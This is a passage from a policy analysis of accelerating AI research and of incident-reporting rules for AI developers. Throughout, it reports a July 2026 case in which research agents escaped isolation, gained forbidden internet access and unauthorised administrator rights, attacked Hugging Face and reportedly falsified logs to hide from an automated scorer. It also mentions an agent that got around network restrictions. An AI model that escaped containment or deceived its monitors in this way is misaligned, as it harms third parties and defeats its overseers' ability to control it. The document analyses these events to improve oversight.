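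If people get their first signal after four doublings of the accelerating process and lose control after ten, the control window is 18 months. Someone who assumed that each later doubling would take as long as the fourth, about 6 months, would expect a window of 37 months.

Taken literally, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 60 months. The twentieth would take about five days, and no real research programme could keep shrinking its doubling time like that. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists three likely obstacles: useful ideas become harder to find, developers have to retrain models from scratch, and experiments need a lot of computing power. If every doubling needed a new model that took at least three months to train and test, growth would become an ordinary exponential around month 47, and A would have doubled about 11 times by month 60.

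That limit is not very reassuring, because A would have grown 128-fold before it took effect. The presentation concludes that none of these obstacles is decisive and that software progress might still become about ten times as fast once AI can fully automate AI research.

Other limits could take effect much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". If two steps each use half of the computing power and AI nearly eliminates what one of them needs, the total falls by only about half. Some steps also have a limit on how much they can improve. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

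### Rising levels and rising rates

METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI models can handle, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

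A shortening doubling time would show that growth is accelerating, which this rapid rise alone does not. METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

The shorter doubling time since 2024 could reflect a one-time improvement, such as a better training method that every company adopted at about the same time, instead of a feedback loop that keeps getting faster. Later estimates do not show the doubling time shrinking further. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months. But the institute measured the length of task that models complete 80% of the time instead of 50%, so its figure is not directly comparable. METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered its time horizons for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days,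 a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

### When the measure runs out at the top

AI capabilities can grow beyond what a test can measure. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found that it had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would reach 128 hours a year later. With faster growth, it could reach 500 hours. The tests might still show only "at least 16 hours" in both cases, so they would not detect the acceleration just when it might begin to matter.

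AI systems reach the top of easier tests sooner. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the test fifteen months later. After that, their scores could hardly rise even if their abilities kept growing, so someone who looked only at the scores might think progress had stopped.

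Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to create because someone has to do each one first to establish how long it takes, so a month-long task takes at least a month to time. If models improve much faster than people can build and time new tasks, the measure will fall behind again.

Tests also miss part of what matters for the feedback loop in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. A company could make rapid progress on optimisation and still lose most of the time it saved to debugging.

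### How a share can jump while progress hardly speeds up

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's AI research and development work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the measured work reached AL5.

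The index is based on internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The result also depends on the threshold for AL4. If Claude did slightly less than "most" of the work on each of many similar tasks in February and slightly more in August, a small improvement would have moved them all into the top category.

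Even an accurate 26% would say little about the speed of research. Suppose AI does a share s of the work ten times as fast as people did and everything else takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing, the whole then becomes

1 / (1 − 0.9 × s)

times as fast. The last column of the table adds the assumption that half of the total time goes on waiting for experiments that AI can't hurry.

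| Share of the work that AI does ten times as fast | Speed-up of the work | Speed-up if half of the time goes on experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 1.005 times |
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 56% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1.8 times |

A rise from 1% to 26% therefore speeds up the work by about 30%, or by 13% if experiments take up half of the time. If experiments are not a bottleneck, most of the gain comes late. Going from 90% to 100% nearly doubles the speed, because the last human tasks were holding up everything else. Someone who concluded at 26% that automation makes little difference could badly underestimate the later speedup.

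The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. The code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Developers may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, which raises AI's share of the work without speeding up the rest.

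Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained twofold acceleration in the company's progress. This is compatible with the index, since AI leading 26% of the work would not be enough to double the speed. It also does not rule out an acceleration of 30% or 50%, which would shorten everyone's time to prepare.

METR had raised a similar objection to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. It also cites evidence that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers in surveys about such effects.

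### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues use the available figures to estimate whether the loop could accelerate without extra staff or computing power. They rewrite the condition that E is above 1 as a product of three terms:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain the first term in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, the return is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, the return is 2. Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third term at about 6.5, using data on how capability rises with training compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI),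 which combines results from many tests into one score.

The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Anthropic staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude had made no difference in February 2025, a fourfold gain over 16 points would be 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%.

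Progress can speed up considerably before the loop reaches the threshold at which it sustains its own acceleration. At 9% per point, the product of the three terms is about 0.6. If extra staff improve efficiency by 1%, the loop eventually adds 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total improvement of 2.5%. At a product of 0.8, the total would be 5%.

The threshold also depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that rate vary a lot. The next table changes only that assumption.

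| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Required productivity gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | initial training (the figure Cunningham and colleagues use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | all stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | all stages of development, estimated in 2026 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, 9% per point would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. But the fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would amount to only 2% to 4% per point. Research also depends on more than how fast people work, including how many chips they have for experiments.

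The average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the current gain would be 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their model also separates the abilities that help AI research from those that matter to the wider economy. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without improving as much at work that is harder to judge. The acceleration would then be mostly invisible in productivity statistics and in what customers can do with the products, so outsiders would need data from inside the companies to see it.

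Based on this calculation, the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself so far, but the margin is uncertain and may be shrinking. A research note by METR (2026) quotes two of the economists as saying that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### What each side would accept as an early signal

The dispute is partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. As METR's note explains, some people say it has begun as soon as AI helps improve AI at all. Others use the term only for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Under the first definition, that would be true of every large AI company.

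Cunningham and colleagues would check whether the productivity gain from each added point of capability is growing. They suggest measuring this with a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from a more capable model. They also want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. These measurements could show that the feedback loop is strengthening before overall progress visibly accelerates, but only if companies take part.

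Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the signal is already strong enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

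Amodei sees internal results that outsiders don't, but his claim of drastic acceleration needs numbers to support it. The claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding of no sustained twofold acceleration, unless the change was very recent or he means less than a doubling. His company also sells the models whose power he describes. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* shows that an earlier warning from Anthropic met with scepticism.

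In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam looks at how OpenAI's models perform on real research tasks and judges the results to be flat. If these tasks are the right test, clear improvement over several successive models would be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. But flat results on a few tasks can't rule out gains elsewhere in the research process.

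*State of play of AI progress*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, considers a more extreme forecast very unlikely. In that forecast, the speedup from AI grows from 2 times to 100 times within a few years. The post objects partly because the forecast speedup includes the time that experiments take. This is a reasonable objection to a hundredfold speedup, but a much smaller speedup could still leave regulators and safety researchers too little time.

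Forecasters disagree too. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His estimate isn't directly comparable with those in the study, since a system might be able to build a successor without tripling the rate of progress.

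### Acting before there is proof

Governments face the same choice as officials did over swine flu in 1976. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting may leave society unprepared. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Waiting is worse when the process is accelerating, because each additional doubling that governments observe as evidence leaves them less time to act on it.

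Some of the training pauses in 2026 followed incidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and paused more in September, after an agent got around its network restrictions. OpenAI was responding to proof of dangerous behaviour, not proof that AI research was accelerating.

Anthropic came closer to acting on a weak signal when it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

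Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal speed limit for all frontier companies, starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait slows an accelerating process most in its later stages. Suppose each doubling in the example with shrinking doubling times requires a new model. A 14-day wait for each model would extend the first four doublings from about 35 months to 37, and the first ten from 54 months to 58. With a 75-day wait, the first ten would take 78 months. More importantly, no doubling could take less time than the wait, which would limit how fast growth could become.

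Real companies would keep working with older models and human researchers during the wait, so the delay would probably be shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
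|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, used throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are uncertain, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

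Even the longest of these delays falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

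The short wait is still easy to justify as a first step under the expected-loss rule from the swine flu case, because it delays useful research by only a few weeks. It also lets Anthropic practise pausing, which it may later have to do quickly. A pause of several years would need stronger evidence, because a false alarm would delay medical treatments and other benefits by years.

Competition limits what one company can achieve alone. Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If rivals continue at full speed, Anthropic could lose its position without delaying the most capable models by much. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has agreed that companies "need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. However, this general agreement does not commit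 any company to a specific delay.

A legal limit would bind the competitors within a country, but Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy, and that large companies could use the rules to keep out smaller ones. Lifland wants to go further than Amodei and pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, using the time to seek an agreement with China. He thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead will last.

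## Incident-reporting deadlines counted in doublings

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. The laws set deadlines in hours and days, but how much a self-amplifying harm grows in 15 days depends on its doubling time. The trigger for the deadline also matters, and in most cases it is a serious harm that has already happened.

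### What the rules require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, they must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

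Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and this leads to death or injury, a developer loses control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk results in harm. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

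New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and keeps the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The final text aligns some key definitions with California's, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

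The EU has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models behind them. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the official text of the incident-reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or select job applicants. The EU has postponed its main requirements for these systems until December 2027 or August 2028, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then.

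Article 55 of the same law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines.

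| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
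| EU AI Act, Article 73 | main high-risk requirements postponed | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | the provider or the user becomes aware of the incident |
| EU code of practice | applies to companies that signed it | 15 days for other serious harm; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

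### The deadlines in doublings

The next table shows how many doublings fit within each deadline, for four different doubling times. An hour is a plausible doubling time for a fast-spreading group of agents, and four months is roughly the recent doubling time for the time horizon of AI models.

| Time allowed | Doubles every hour | Doubles every day | Doubles every week | Doubles every 4 months |
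|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 2 days | 48 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 72 hours | 72 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.025 |
| 5 days | 120 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 10 days | 240 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| 15 days | 360 | 15 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| 22 days | 528 | 22 | 3.1 | 0.18 |

The last row adds the seven days that Article 73 gives an authority to act after it receives a report.

No real process doubles 72 times, because that would multiply it by almost 5 × 10^21. Growth would stop for lack of machines long before the report arrived. Agents that started on a single machine and doubled every hour would fill nearly all of a million reachable machines within about a day, so a report filed after 72 hours would describe damage already done.

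If a harm doubles every day, it grows 8-fold in 72 hours and almost 33,000-fold in 15 days, so the choice of deadline makes a large difference. If it doubles every week, it grows by about a third in 72 hours and a little more than fourfold in 15 days. If it doubles every four months, it grows by only 9% in 15 days, so a shorter deadline would gain almost nothing.

A report can help contain a harm only if someone can still act on it within the control window. In the opening case, where the harm doubles every 6 hours and the window is about 20 hours, even a 24-hour deadline is too long. The developer itself has to stop such a harm, and a report to the government is useful mainly for warning other companies and preventing a repeat.

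### When the clock starts

Suppose a group of agents starts from one, doubles every day, and comes to its developer's attention at 10,000, after about 13 days. With a 72-hour reporting deadline, the law limits only the last 3 of about 16 doublings.

New York's reporting deadline is harder to delay than California's. Under California's law, a company could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident while its investigation is still open, but New York's 72 hours begin once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident covered by the law has occurred.

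If developers have to report only after someone is harmed, more machines will be compromised before a report is due. Suppose each compromised machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a serious injury. The chance of at least one injury reaches 50% at about 7,000 machines. If an injury happens at that point and is discovered two doublings later, about 28,000 machines will be compromised by then. Most of the growth can therefore happen before any report is made, even if the developer reports the injury as soon as it learns of it.

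The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 widens the reporting trigger somewhat. According to Latham & Watkins, an indirect causal link between an AI system and harm would be enough, such as when the system's faulty medical analysis contributes to the harm, but harm would still be required. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a legal analysis, says that authorities may struggle to apply the threshold for a "serious" incident consistently.

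Some dangers, such as faster AI research, are not incidents under any of these rules, so they trigger no incident report. The nearest equivalent is in California, where large developers must send the state a summary every three months of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally (AI Safety Newsletter, *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*). New York will require a similar summary. A process that doubles every four months would not complete a doubling between reports, so the interval is short enough if the companies measure the right things.

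The state rules also don't cover people who run someone else's open-weight model. Someone who releases self-copying agents built on such a model has no duty to report them, and the model's developer may never find out. Members of the public can send reports to the California office but aren't required to.

### The rules applied to July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that these deadlines matter little if nothing triggers them. New York's law was not yet in force, and Article 73 would not have applied to a research test that OpenAI ran on its own models. The table below assumes New York's law had been in force and gives the date by which each early signal would have required a report.

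| Signal | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: staff notice messages between agents and forbidden internet access | reportable only as dangerous deception | probably not reportable |
| 27 June: responders see agents using a server to communicate and reach other machines | reportable only as dangerous deception; due 30 June in New York, 12 July in California | weak case for a serious cybersecurity breach; due 2 July |
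| 5 July: responders find unauthorised administrators on the server | as above; due 8 July in New York, 20 July in California | stronger case; due 10 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI realises its agents probably attacked Hugging Face | as above; due 23 July in New York, 4 August in California | reportable as a cyberattack; due 25 July |

The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nobody has put the damage near $1 billion, so it could count as a critical safety incident in California only through the deception category. The same would be true in New York if it defines the term the same way. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that agents falsified logs to hide their actions. But the agents were mostly hiding from an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Lawyers could argue over whether that was deception "against the developer", and whether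 a hacking test falls under the exception for tests.

The code of practice comes closest to providing an early warning. A report on the break-in of 5 July would have been due on 10 July, the day before agents took data from Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have argued that a break-in on its own server was not "serious". It is also doubtful whether the code covers an unreleased research model like the one most of the agents used.

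Once OpenAI understood what had happened, the deadlines made no difference, because it told the public the next day. A better reporting trigger on 27 June would have helped far more than a shorter deadline on 20 July. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI also filed a report in California, since SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries, but only in anonymised, aggregated form.

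### How outbreak rules start earlier

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, can require a country to report an outbreak before it causes serious harm. A country must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. It then has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if an event *may* be an international emergency. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. For a few diseases, including a new type of human influenza, a single case is enough, so the swine flu at Fort Dix would probably qualify today.

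The two steps add up to 72 hours, the same as New York's deadline, but the count starts from a suspicious event. A similar test for AI could be whether an event was unexpected and whether it could spread beyond the company. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders could have answered yes to both, because supposedly isolated agents were communicating and reaching other machines. The report would have been due by 30 June, eleven days before the attack.

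Countries don't always keep to the schedule. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019 and asked China about it on 1 January. China replied on 3 January, although the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a month after it learned of the cluster. An epidemic that doubles every 3 to 7 days doubles between four and ten times in a month, so the slow decision left time for far more growth than the late reply did.

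Frieden and colleagues proposed a simpler target in *The Lancet* in 2021, known as 7-1-7. Health services should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within 1 day of detection, and complete the first response measures within another 7. This schedule counts the hidden period, which the AI rules leave out. Bochner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on 41 past health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda:

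| Step | Events that met the target |
|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 54% |
| Notification within 1 day | 71% |
| First response within 7 days | 49% |
| All three | 27% |

Detection was a much greater problem than notification in those countries, but OpenAI's main delay came after detection. Its monitoring caught the June break-in within about a day, but recognition took another 23 days. Timing each step separately shows which one needs fixing, unlike a single reporting deadline.

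The 15 days that 7-1-7 allows are too long for a harm that doubles every day, and a schedule fixed in days will suit only some processes. Developers could keep the three steps but set the length of each in doublings. They would have to guess the doubling time in advance, so a cautious version would use the fastest growth they consider realistic.

### Near misses, growth rates and precursors

Other industries collect reports of events that could have caused harm but didn't. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent reports of near misses to a confidential system run by NASA since 1976. The US nuclear regulator calculates the probability that an event at a power plant would have led to core damage, and counts the event as an accident precursor if that probability was at least one in a million.

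AI developers could report events such as an agent leaving its sandbox or using credentials it was not supposed to have. The OECD already uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. However, the nuclear method would be hard to copy. Engineers know how a reactor's pumps and valves can fail together, but nobody can calculate the chance that two agents exchanging messages will become 700 agents attacking another company. A list of specific events would be less precise but much easier to apply.

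A rule could also require developers to report growth, for example any unauthorised group that had at least 50 agents and had doubled at least twice in a day. The message board of July 2026 had 53 posting agents three hours after its first message, so it would have met this condition at about 02:00 on 9 July. That was two days before agents took data from Hugging Face, so a 24-hour reporting deadline would have left a day to respond.

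The minimum size keeps the alarm from going off when a group grows from one agent to four. Waiting for a steady doubling time, as the worm detector by Zou and colleagues does, would have been a mistake here, because the board's growth slowed sharply after three hours even though its ability to spread discoveries kept increasing. The alarm also requires someone to count the agents, which OpenAI was not doing in July.

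A rise in reported near misses is hard to interpret, because the count also rises when companies report a larger share of them. Regulators could reduce this problem by also asking each company how many agents it ran and how many transcripts it checked.

### First steps agreed in advance

Reporting an incident does not stop the harm, and most of the rules don't specify what must happen next. California's office must review the reports it receives, and Article 73 gives authorities up to a week to take measures. When harm grows quickly, the developer needs a first step it can take without waiting for a decision, much as some networks automatically limit a worm's spread.

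For AI agents, the first step could be to stop launching new ones, cut existing ones off from the internet and revoke their shared credentials. A suitable trigger would be proof that supposedly isolated agents are communicating. This step would have applied by 27 June at the latest and delayed one evaluation by perhaps a few days. OpenAI's new rule of pausing unless staff can quickly show that an alarm is false follows the same principle.

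The agreement also needs a condition for restarting after a pause. OpenAI paused its evaluations on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. The agreement could require staff to explain how the agents had communicated and to show that the same route no longer works, testing a small group of agents before a large one.

Stopping quickly can destroy evidence. OpenAI erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt the server in early July. Article 73 bars providers from altering a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless they inform the authorities first. The rule is sensible as long as it allows an emergency stop. Providers could often stop quickly and still preserve the evidence by copying the server's contents.

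American companies have begun to agree on controls, but not on automatic stops. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports its deadlines. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to hire outside auditors and announce how they will monitor models that access systems "in unexpected ways", and by 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls. The listed milestones don't specify what a company must do when its monitoring finds something.

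### Why companies and governments might resist

A broad duty to report near misses could overwhelm regulators. Anthropic's system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. If one in a thousand contained a reportable near miss, that company alone would file more than 5,000 reports a year. Regulators could ask for individual reports only on a short list of events and for monthly totals of everything else. They would still need staff who can tell which reports matter, and those staff would spend some of their time on false alarms.

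Keeping reports secret makes companies more willing to file them but limits who can use the information. The laws in California and New York allow reports to be shared with other public bodies but don't give potential victims a right to see them. A report from OpenAI in early July might never have reached Hugging Face. Regulators could share the technical traces of an attack without naming the company or giving details of its models. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server, so quickly comparing such traces with every large developer's records might have identified the source before 20 July.

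Companies also worry that a report will be used as evidence against them in court. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. A similar protection for AI developers could cover the act of reporting without excusing the damage. Fines for failing to report are a weak incentive by comparison, since New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

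Reporting an incident can also help rivals or lead them to punish whoever reported it. After South Africa reported the Omicron coronavirus variant in November 2021, many countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. A government that expects similar treatment after admitting an AI incident has a reason to wait. This incentive is the main obstacle to sharing warnings between the United States and China.

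### The US–China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements, which use the same words for the channel. The American statement calls the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers.

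Officials had been discussing an emergency channel since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time, says that Chinese officials tend to see American proposals for limits as a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

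An incident channel between the two countries has to connect to each one's domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist whom VOA interviewed, says that both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggests that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give much earlier warning but would also produce more alerts and reveal more about each country's models.

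The deadlines would also add up. If an American company took 72 hours to report and the government took another 24 to decide whether to warn China, a harm that doubled every day would grow 16-fold before the warning arrived, on top of its growth before discovery.

Little is public about how the channel will work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that upcoming talks in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue and that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

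Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when they would apply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

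By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. They could begin with a list of contacts and regular test messages, which would reveal nothing about either side's models. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Otherwise, a warning from an unfamiliar official about an AI system attacking Chinese networks could look like an excuse for a deliberate attack, and more doublings would pass while the warning was checked.
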